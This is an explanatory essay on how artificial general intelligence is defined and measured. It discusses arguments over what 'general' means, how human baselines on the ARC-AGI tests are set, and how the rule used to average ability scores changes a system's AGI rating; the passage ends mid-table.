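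In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth colleague argue that evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive. Walking across a room feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier to program. They say Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

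Hassabis objected that LeCun had confused general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every computable environment. Hassabis makes the weaker claim that the human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are general in neither sense. Even if the brain could in principle compute anything, which they doubt, limited time, memory and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

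A system can indeed learn only a sliver of all possible tasks. Consider rules that take ten yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 2^1,024 such rules, a number with 309 digits, and no one could learn more than a minute fraction of them. But nearly all of them have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorize its answer for each of the 1,024 combinations of facts. Failing to find a pattern in these rules is therefore hardly a defect of intelligence.

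The same problem affects their appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. That average includes problems with no pattern to learn. The world has many patterns, so a learner can do well on nearly every problem it will meet while doing no better than chance on the rest.

Hassabis's version has a different weakness, because allowing "enough time, memory and data" makes generality too easy to achieve. A laptop with unlimited memory could run any program, but people seem more general than a laptop because they can work out for themselves, reasonably quickly, what to do in a new situation.

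Much of this dispute is about what "general" means. Goldfeder and colleagues call it a contradiction to describe an intelligence as general when it covers only what people can do. But the word usually means broad for the purpose at hand. Human intelligence is general in that sense, just as a general store is general without stocking everything.

Some of the disagreement is real, though, because it affects what researchers should build. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This is a superhuman version of the learning reading, so in one respect LeCun's side sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. They don't expect one system to master all the tasks at once, and they leave "useful" undefined.

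Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialized systems will outperform general ones, so the best system for folding proteins won't be the best for folding laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. GPT-6 Astra is some evidence against this prediction, because it saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath and also scored 73 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. A specialist could hardly do much better on the mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that one system might succeed by containing specialized parts, and such a system could be general by anyone's standard.

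### Never wrong and never outdone

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that, under certain definitions, no system that people trust can both avoid all errors and match people at every task.

Their definitions are strict. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". People *trust* it if they assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving each problem that a person can provably solve.

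The proof resembles Turing's argument about the machine that contains a copy of its own examiner. Suppose the system, A, always gives some answer, and let G be a program that queries A about whether G will eventually stop. G runs forever if A answers that it will stop, and stops at once if A answers anything else.

1. If A said that G stops, G would run forever, and A would have made a false claim.
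2. A never makes false claims, so A doesn't say that G stops.
3. Therefore G stops.

Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and be certain that G stops, but A can never give that answer. People can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A lacks human-level reasoning. The argument depends on trust because someone who suspected that A might be wrong could not be sure of step 2. A system can therefore have any two of the three properties but not all three. The full proof also covers systems that sometimes fail to answer or that answer partly at random.

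The difficulty remains even if a system can give probabilities instead of definite answers. If the system always finishes its calculation, and any probability it gives is within 25 percentage points of the truth, then it must decline to answer about some program that stops at least 99 percent of the time. Teaching A about G doesn't help either, because the improved system will have a new G.

The result is sound, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns a problem built to refer to the system being tested, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their definition of human-level reasoning is also an extreme form of the every-task standard, since a single failure disqualifies a system that matches people on everything else.

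People have similar blind spots. If you ask a friend, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" and insist on a yes or a no, either answer is wrong. If the friend stays silent, the correct answer is no, and everyone else in the room can say so. That doesn't make the friend less intelligent than the others, who would be just as stuck if the question were put to them. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that such problems exist for any accurate system that people trust, not that human reasoning is superior overall.

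The result is mainly a reason not to require AGI both to make no errors and to succeed at literally every task, because no trusted system could do both. It doesn't rule out a system that makes occasional mistakes, or one that people can beat at a few unusual problems.

Bastounis, Campodonico and van der Schaar (2024) argue in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* that an AI will give wrong but plausible answers infinitely often, even in basic arithmetic, if it always answers and reasons consistently when the same problem is worded differently. To avoid ever being wrong, they argue, it must be able to say "I don't know". Errors can occur infinitely often and still be very rare, so this result also sets no limit on how accurate a system can be in practice.

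### Which mixture of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is AGI" is incomplete, like "this town is to the left". To complete it, a speaker has to specify a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and how much computing power and time the system may use. Majumdar lists nine requirements for the system, including breadth, learning, robustness and knowing when it is likely to fail. The breadth requirement is an exact form of the most-tasks reading, under which the system may fail at a set share of the tasks that come up, say 5 percent, and must succeed at the rest.

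Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be AGI for one mixture of tasks and not for another. The proof compares a world containing only a task the system does well with a world containing only a task it does badly. This is correct for breadth, though almost too easy. It is less convincing for all nine requirements together, because one of them is that practice on other tasks improves performance, and the proof doesn't show that this holds in a world with a single task.

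A second theorem concerns small changes in the mixture of tasks. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes can stop a system from being AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and a system never fails. Replacing 1 percent of its tasks with a task it can't do would raise its failure rate only to 1 percent. More than 5 percent of the tasks would have to change to exceed the limit. A tiny change is enough only if the system was already close to the limit.

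Majumdar concludes that predictions of when AGI will arrive have no formal meaning unless they specify the tasks. That is true, but most useful words also lack a formal meaning until someone specifies the context. Whether someone is a good driver depends on the roads, and a person who drives well in rural Norway might do badly in central Cairo. People still talk sensibly about good drivers, because they have ordinary roads in mind and because some drivers do well almost anywhere. Similarly, if a system met the requirements for every mixture of tasks that anyone seriously proposed, it would no longer matter which mixture was chosen.

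Another of Majumdar's results explains where the every-task standard comes from. If a system has to do well on average over any possible mixture of tasks, it has to do well on every task, because the mixture might consist entirely of its worst one. People who won't specify which tasks matter, or how much, therefore demand success at all of them. Once they do specify, a system can fail at some tasks and still be general, as Sacks was.

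## Which people set the human standard, and how their performance is measured

People who agree on which tasks a general system must do can still disagree about how well it must do them. "Human level" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses which humans to compare the system with and measures how well they do. In chess, for example, a system that plays a passable game is better than most adults but would lose easily to Magnus Carlsen.

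### Five candidates

The usual candidates are typical adults, educated adults, experts, the best person at each task, and humanity as a whole.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses typical adults as the standard for *minimal AGI*, the lowest level on his scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, such a system can handle the cognitive tasks that most people perform. *Full AGI* would cover everything human minds can do, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later.

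The best argument for using typical adults as the standard is that people are the clearest examples of general intelligence. A definition that most people fail must therefore be wrong, just as a definition of "bird" that excluded most sparrows would be. This rules out requiring an AGI to do everything that any human can do.

One objection to using typical adults as the standard is that people hope AGI will bring cures and fear it will cause catastrophes because of what exceptional people, not ordinary ones, can do, such as make scientific discoveries. Gubrud's 1997 definition also seems to refer to trained people, since a typical adult can't manage a mine or fly an airplane. These are good reasons to name the higher standard separately, as Legg does, but they don't show that typical adults lack general intelligence.

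Typical adults also set a very low standard for anything that takes training. Most adults speak no Hungarian, so a system that speaks none would match them. It might be fairer to compare the system with a typical adult who has had a month's training in each task.

The education requirement in Burnell and colleagues' sample avoids part of this problem, because many real-world tasks depend on schooling. The resulting standard suits a system meant for office work, but a farmer who left school at 12 might fall below it on several abilities and still be generally intelligent.

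Another proposal is the "Turing-AGI Test", described in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. A system is trained for a job, such as call-center operator, and then does the job with ongoing feedback. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human, which is much the same comparison an employer would make. But nobody is skilled at every job, so a system that could pass the test for any job would be far more capable than any one person.

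Suppose that a doctor, a lawyer and a programmer take exams in all three fields.

| | Medicine | Law | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 90% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Lawyer | 30% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Programmer | 30% | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| Median in each field | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Best in each field | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A system that scores 40 percent in every field beats the median in all three, but its average is lower than that of any of the three people. To match the expert in each field, a system needs 90 percent in all three, and none of the people comes close to that. When people specialize, a field-by-field comparison can therefore set a standard below every actual person's average if it uses the typical person, or above everyone's if it uses experts.

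Using the best human as the standard is a problem because a researcher could raise it just by testing more people. On an IQ scale, where the average is 100, the highest score among 10 randomly chosen people will be about 123 on average. Among 1,000 people, it will be about 149.

The highest standard is humanity as a whole, which can do things that no individual can, such as design and build an airliner. This standard is reasonable for a system meant to replace whole industries. But people achieve these things by dividing the work among thousands of specialists, so a system that falls short of the standard could still be as intelligent as a person.

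### An inflated picture of human ability

People often assume they know how well humans perform, and they tend to overestimate it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner named this bias *anthropofabulation* in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). The word combines anthropocentrism (treating humans as the measure of other minds) with confabulation about how well humans perform.

Buckner was writing about chimpanzees. Skeptics said that chimpanzees lack a "theory of mind", the ability to represent what others see or think, because they don't reason abstractly about mental states across many situations. But Daniel Povinelli, a leading skeptic, had conceded that people don't rely on this ability most of the time either. The skeptics illustrated their standard with experiments that children should pass and other animals should fail, but many of those experiments had never been performed.

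Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, finds the same bias in criticism of AI. Critics often complain that neural networks need huge numbers of examples, while people can learn from one. Buckner replies that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets far more than one example. At ten images a second, the infant receives 6,000 views of the toy, and the brain may replay the experience many times during sleep. Buckner thinks tens of thousands of examples might be a fair count, though the number depends heavily on what counts as an example.

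Researchers can also underestimate human ability by testing people who are tired, confused or in a hurry. They may then announce too soon that a machine has surpassed it.

Both mistakes are easier to avoid when researchers test people carefully. More than 2,000 people have taken the ARC tests, yet published figures for human performance on them range from about 50 percent to 100 percent.

### Chollet's definition and the first ARC test

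The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC test in 2019 alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how skilled it already is. Suppose two people who start with the same knowledge reach the same level at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but the first has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense. A chess program might beat both yet show very little intelligence by this measure if it needed millions of games or its programmers supplied the strategy.

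A test of this kind has to limit the advantage of prior knowledge. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, but no language or specialist knowledge.

Two people tried the 100 private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97 and 98 percent, and between them they solved all 100 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*).

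Crowd workers did much worse on the public puzzles. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people online and typically gave each five puzzles, with three attempts at each puzzle. They paid each person $10, with a possible $1 bonus. On the public evaluation set, the workers solved 64 percent of the puzzles on average, and 48 percent on the first attempt. About a third of the workers solved every puzzle they tried, and 17 percent solved none.

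About ten people tried each puzzle in that set, and 98.8 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them. The experiment therefore gives a human score of 64 percent for an average person and nearly 99 percent for a group.

Chollet and colleagues say the private puzzles have generally turned out to be harder than the public ones. The two original testers therefore probably did better because they were more able or more motivated than a typical crowd worker, and nothing suggests that they were a random sample.

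In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 percent on a similar set of puzzles, and 88 percent with far more computing power. Chollet and colleagues write that the model surpassed "the nominal human baseline". Both scores were well above the crowd workers' average but below those of the two original testers, so whether the model outperformed humans depended on which group set the standard.

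### A human score that no individual achieved

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has a listed human score of 100 percent. This is a panel score, meaning that each task was solved by at least two people within two attempts, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* states that about nine or ten people tried each task. No individual is known to have solved all of them.

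A panel can do very well on puzzles that most of its members can't solve. The table shows the chance that a panel of ten solves a puzzle, assuming its members work independently.

| Share of people who can solve the puzzle | Chance that at least one of ten solves it | Chance that at least two of ten solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% |

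The human panel's score also had to be 100 percent, however hard the puzzles were, because the developers tested a large pool of candidate puzzles and dropped any that fewer than two people could solve. Even a puzzle that only one person in ten can solve has a 26 percent chance of being kept, so the final test probably includes some very hard ones.

Individuals did much worse than the panel. *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* (Johnivan, 2025) reported a human average of 60 percent at the test's launch. According to the technical paper, the 407 participants succeeded in 62 percent of their attempts across all the candidate puzzles. For the puzzles that the developers kept, the figure was 66 or 75 percent, depending on how they averaged the results.

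But the puzzles they kept include a training set that is easier than the sets used for scoring. Judging by the paper's chart, about 4.8 people solved a typical puzzle in the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to score AI systems. The average person therefore solved about 53 percent of these puzzles if nine people tried each one, or slightly less if ten did. A system that scored 60 percent would do at least as well as the average participant, despite being 40 points below the listed human score.

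These averages may underestimate what people could do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they had a reason to abandon hard puzzles and look for easy ones. The researchers also counted any puzzle that someone viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt.

Pooling results makes machines look better too. In a 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1, the best program solved 20 percent of the private puzzles, but 49 percent were solved by at least one program. Reporting 49 percent as AI's score that year would be misleading, and so is comparing a human panel's pooled score with the score of a single system.

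A panel score is still useful for showing that people can solve a puzzle without special training. A test of whether a machine can do everything that ordinary people can do can fairly include a puzzle that two members of the public solved. But requiring a machine to solve every such puzzle is a demanding standard, because the two people who solved one may not have solved the next.

### Games without instructions

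ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of colored cells and can take a handful of actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, which become harder and build on what the player learned earlier. A player must complete every level to finish the game.

ARC Prize describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing center in San Francisco. They played each game only once. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate games, most of which didn't make the final test. A game could be included only if at least two people finished it. ARC Prize concludes that ARC-AGI-3 is "100% solvable by humans".

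ARC Prize also published results for the 25 public games. The attempts in its table add up to 342, and players finished the game in 145 of them, or 42 percent. One game accounts for 54 of the attempts, but excluding it raises the completion rate only to 45 percent.

The share of players who finished varied widely between games. All ten players of one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another and 2 of 12 finished a third. Either of those two games would have failed to qualify for the test if one fewer person had finished it. The share was above half in 6 of the 25 games, exactly half in 4, and below half in the other 15.

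People can therefore finish every game, but a typical attempt fails. The public games are also meant to be easier than the private ones ARC Prize uses to score AI systems, so the completion rate on the private games may well be lower.

Players who didn't finish a game may still have learned something. In one game with ten levels, four people finished and another four completed nine levels. Some people may also have given up too soon. Across the study, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had about 20 minutes for each game. With more time or a bigger reward, some who failed would probably have finished.

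### How the score works

A completion rate doesn't show how efficiently a player learned, so the score for ARC-AGI-3 also depends on the number of actions. For each level, the formula is:

score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline, and *a* is the number the system took. A system that matches the baseline gets 100 percent, one that takes twice as many actions gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. A system gets zero for any level it doesn't complete.

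Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so a system that completes only the first four can't score more than 10/15, or 67 percent. The final score is the average over all the games.

At launch, *h* was the number of actions taken by the second-best of about ten players. ARC Prize later switched to the median player because luck had too much influence. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could prevent even an excellent player from matching the baseline. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent, so that a very good result on one level could make up for a slightly worse result on another. The maximum score for a whole game is still 100 percent.

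The median covers only players who completed the level. Suppose ten people try a level and six complete it, in 20, 24, 30, 36, 45 and 60 actions. The table shows how a system that needs 36 actions would score against three different baselines.

| Baseline | Actions | System's score |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best player | 24 | 44% |
| Median of the six who completed the level | 36 | 100% |
| Median of all ten, counting the other four as slowest | 60 | 115% |

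When the number of players is even, ARC Prize's scoring rules use the slower of the two in the middle, so the second baseline is 36, not 30. ARC Prize doesn't use the last baseline, but it is the closest of the three to a typical person who tries the level. If fewer than half of the players completed a level, the typical person would have failed it, so there would be no action count for that baseline.

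The change also made no difference on some of the most important levels. When only two or three people complete a level, the median player under these rules is also the second-best. In the published table, this happened on the last level of 5 of the 25 public games. In two of those games, the slower of the only two people who finished the last level set its baseline.

### Objections to the metric

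The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cautioned at launch that "machines and humans aren't measured on the same scale". The headline comparison put humans at 100 percent and leading AI models below 1 percent. The human figure meant that at least two people had finished each game, while the AI figure was an efficiency score for a single system.

The published data set an upper limit on the average person's score. For five of the public games, the table lists how many levels each player completed. If those players had been perfectly efficient on every completed level, they would have averaged 67 percent. Their real average must have been lower, because some players always need more actions than the median. These five games were also easier than most, with a completion rate of 56 percent.

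Critics also object that squaring makes systems look worse than they are. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, so a system that completed every level just within that limit would score only 4 percent. Most people would not expect a system with that score to have finished every game.

But the early models hadn't done anything like that. Since every completed level earns at least 4 percent, Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.5 percent means it completed at most an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily. So although the metric exaggerated the gap between people and AI, most of the gap was real.

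A third complaint was that the official test initially allowed no special harness. A team at Duke University built one that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 percent on a version of one game, but the model scored 0 percent on another game with or without it. Chollet argued that a general intelligence should handle a new task without task-specific help, since ordinary people can.

Only 2 of 14 people finished the game on which the harness made no difference, so it is generous to say that "ordinary people can." But at least 10 of them completed six or more of its nine levels, far better than the model's zero, so Chollet was right that the model lacked something most people have.

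### What Astra's scores compare

Six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in the one that preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize reports that in the second harness it beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average.

The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so it sets a higher standard for Astra than typical players would. Astra was clearly better on this test than a typical member of the public. It finished nearly all the private games, while most human attempts at the easier public games failed.

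A score of 62.7 percent may be better than the average person would do, even though the human score is 100 percent. The average person could have scored at most 67 percent on five of the easier games. Nobody can be certain without individual scores for people on the private games.

It isn't obvious which harness compares Astra with people more fairly. In the standard harness, Astra must rely on the notes it chooses to keep, much as Henry Molaison, who had amnesia, might have had to. Human test-takers could remember their earlier moves, so the harness that preserves Astra's reasoning seems closer to human conditions. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Equal treatment is a good reason to use the standard harness for comparing models with each other, but not for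 comparing them with people.

Other differences favor Astra. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time before each move without losing points. People played about nine games in 90 minutes. They could have thought longer before each move, but had little reason to because their bonus depended on finishing games, not on using few actions.

The score also doesn't count what a player learned before the game began, which matters a great deal under Chollet's definition. Astra had been trained on vast amounts of data, and the people had decades of experience, with some having played a lot of video games. ARC Prize tried to limit the advantage of prior learning by making each game new and avoiding words and familiar symbols, but no one has a good way to compare a lifetime of experience with a training run. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn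 an unfamiliar game in few moves, but weaker evidence about how efficiently it acquires skills overall, because most of its learning happened before the game began.

The games are also simpler than most of life. ARC Prize, which declined to call Astra an AGI, points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. A person who plays them well may be bad at calming an angry customer, and the same could be true of a machine.

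### What a sound baseline needs

ARC Prize has published far more about its human players than most benchmark developers do. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit.

The people tested should resemble the people the claim is about. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022), Cowley, Natter and colleagues describe a study that tested a single person and claimed that a program had surpassed human performance at classifying images. They recommend a suitably large and varied sample that excludes members of the research team. ARC-AGI-3's sample was large, but it included only people who could get to a testing center in San Francisco for a 90-minute session. That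 sample is probably good enough to show that members of the public can do the tasks, but not that the typical adult does them 42 percent of the time.

Researchers should also give people a reason to try. ARC Prize excluded sessions from players who rushed through games and abandoned the hard ones, apparently because they had misunderstood how the bonus worked. Excluding them is sensible if the aim is to measure ability, but it makes people look better than a simple average would. In the crowd-worker study, a quarter of the people given evaluation puzzles dropped out before the end. LeGris and colleagues estimated that the average would have been 56 percent if the dropouts had failed all their remaining puzzles, and 69 percent if they had solved them all.

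Testing conditions can change a human score as much as the choice of people. Kang and colleagues asked 153 participants questions about images. Participants got 67 percent right when they saw an image for only 80 milliseconds and read the question afterward, and 81 percent right when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. On one benchmark, the gap between the best and worst conditions was 24 points. Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat people who saw the image briefly, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and had unlimited time.

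Burnell and colleagues say that people and AI systems should get the same instructions, response format and tools. This is a good starting point, but identical conditions aren't always fair. In Kang and colleagues' study, people did badly on questions about tiny details in large images, probably because they couldn't zoom in, a problem a model might not have. Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to consider such differences in advance, including that people get tired and forget things. A test meant to compare reasoning shouldn't depend on eyesight or stamina.

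A human baseline can also reveal problems with the answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as humor, irony and morality. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7 percent of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45 percent of the time, slightly less than if they had guessed. A system that scored 60 percent on that test would outscore people only because it agreed more often with the person who wrote the key.

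Readers need to know who was tested, and how, to interpret a comparison between AI and human performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, recommends that developers state how many people they tested, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the test conditions and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. If they didn't test people, they should explain why.

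Human scores also need margins of error. If 5 of 10 people solve a puzzle, the share of the population who could solve it could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent. The completion rate for ARC-AGI-3's public games is more precise because it combines 342 attempts, but its margin of error is still at least five points either way. The true margin is wider because the same people played several games. A system that finished 45 percent of those games could not be clearly ranked above or below the people who took the test.

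## Measuring intelligence along separate abilities

The games in ARC-AGI-3 all mainly test how quickly a player can make sense of something new. A system could beat everyone at them and still be unable to remember a conversation the next day. Some researchers therefore test a list of abilities separately and report the scores as an *ability profile*. AI systems tend to have very uneven profiles, which researchers call *jaggedness*. Getting a verdict from a profile also requires an *aggregation rule*, which turns the separate scores into one number or a pass or fail. Two people who agree on every score can reach opposite verdicts if they use different rules.

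### Performance and breadth

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues presented in 2023, rates performance and breadth separately. A superb chess program has higher performance but less breadth than a mediocre all-purpose chatbot, so neither is simply ahead of the other. The framework therefore describes a series of stages rather than a single threshold.

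Burnell and colleagues, including Morris, write that there was still no clear way to tell how far a system is from matching human abilities. Two later frameworks are meant to measure that distance, each using a list of ten abilities.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. An AI gets up to ten points for each ability, and the total is its "AGI Score", with 100 percent meaning AGI. Morris and colleagues had instead set their levels by percentiles of performance.

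"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and looking at which results rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. If people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on a general-knowledge quiz, but not especially well at mentally rotating shapes, the first two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory has a general factor at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

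The table gives the paper's scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
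| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the center of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
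| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for two abilities and none of the ten points for storing new memories. Those ten points cover linking new pieces of information (four), remembering the gist of stories and events (three) and remembering things word for word (three).

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and leave people to grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the test questions, but it also means two graders can give the same model different scores.

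The grading is also coarse. GPT-5 got zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that it hallucinated on more than 30 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, which is a high rate but far from all of them. (Adam Khoja is another of the paper's authors.) A system that scores zero may therefore still succeed some of the time.

A perfect score requires more than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a college degree. Their sample questions cover Iran's Guardian Council, the pose of ancient Greek statues, an integral, and which of two musical notes is higher. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one. Three of the points are for producing images and short videos, and without software or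 a camera, hardly anyone can produce a video of a person typing.

The paper gives no scores for people, so nobody can say how many would score 100 percent. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The criticism is fair because the paper's definition is a comparison with people.

### How the rule changes the result

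The AGI Score is an *arithmetic mean*, the ordinary kind of average, of ten scores. The scores could also be combined using the *geometric mean*, the tenth root of their product, which is zero if any score is zero. Another option is to take the *minimum*, on the theory that a system is only as good as its worst ability. GPT-5 scores 57 percent by the arithmetic mean and zero by the other two rules.

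The table shows what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage improved a little and its other nine scores stayed the same.

| Rule | Storage at 0% | Storage at 1% | Storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 39% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 1% | 30% |

Raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 1 percent would add 39 points to its geometric mean, though no user would notice the improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues list storage as zero in their table but describe current models as "near 0%" in their discussion. Most of GPT-5's score under this rule would therefore depend on whether a grader rounds down.

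If the pass mark were 50 percent, GPT-5 would pass by the arithmetic mean and fail by the minimum. At the official pass mark of 100 percent, all the rules give the same result, because each gives 100 only when all ten abilities have full marks. Under the arithmetic mean, even a pass mark just above 95 would require more than five out of ten in every ability, since the other nine can contribute at most 90 points. The choice of rule therefore mostly affects how close to AGI a system is judged to be, and has much less effect on what the system would need to qualify.

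### Fourati's coherence measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for severe weaknesses. Fourati's alternative uses a whole family of averages:

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, and *p* sets how much unevenness lowers the average, with a smaller *p* lowering it more. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the *harmonic mean*. A system with scores of 90 and 10 on two abilities gets 50, 30 and 18 by these three averages, while a system with two scores of 50 gets 50 by all three.

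Fourati calculates the average for every value of *p* from −1 to 1, then takes the mean of the results. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier given GPT-5 a total of 58 percent, but it scores 24 percent on the coherence measure. GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 percent.

| Value of *p* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

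The 16 percent for GPT-5 in the middle column should be zero. Fourati replaces a score of zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the calculation from breaking down, and taking the tenth root turns that tiny number into a much larger one. With a true zero, the coherence score would be about 22 percent instead of 24.

Fourati cites low scores on hard reasoning tests as evidence that the lower figures are more accurate. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 scored about 6 percent on another such test. But a model's score depends on how difficult the test is. It would not be hard to find a benchmark on which GPT-5 scored 58 percent, and that result would support the arithmetic mean just as well.

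A bigger problem is that the coherence measure can give the same score to people with very different abilities. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories after brain surgery, would score close to zero on memory storage. Suppose he scored exactly zero there and 100 percent on everything else. His arithmetic mean would be 90 percent, his geometric mean zero, and his coherence score about 36 percent. Someone who scored 36 percent on every ability would get the same coherence score. That score can't be right as a measure of intelligence, since Molaison could reason and converse well and the other person would struggle with nearly everything.

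To support the stricter rules, Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. They also warn that the total score can mislead, because a system could score 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage, which they say would be a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

GPT-5 did a lot of useful work with no long-term storage, whereas an engine with a missing part usually doesn't run at all. How much a weakness matters depends on how many abilities a typical task needs. If every task needed only one ability, and tasks were spread evenly over the ten, the arithmetic mean would be the share of tasks a system could do. A single zero would make every task impossible if each one needed all ten abilities.

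The next table covers the cases in between. The calculations assume that each score is the chance that a system succeeds at the part of a task that needs that ability, that these chances are independent, and that the abilities a task needs are chosen at random. The last column is for an imaginary system that scores 57 percent on every ability.

| Abilities each task needs | GPT-5's profile | Even profile |
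|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 31% | 32% |
| 3 | 17% | 19% |
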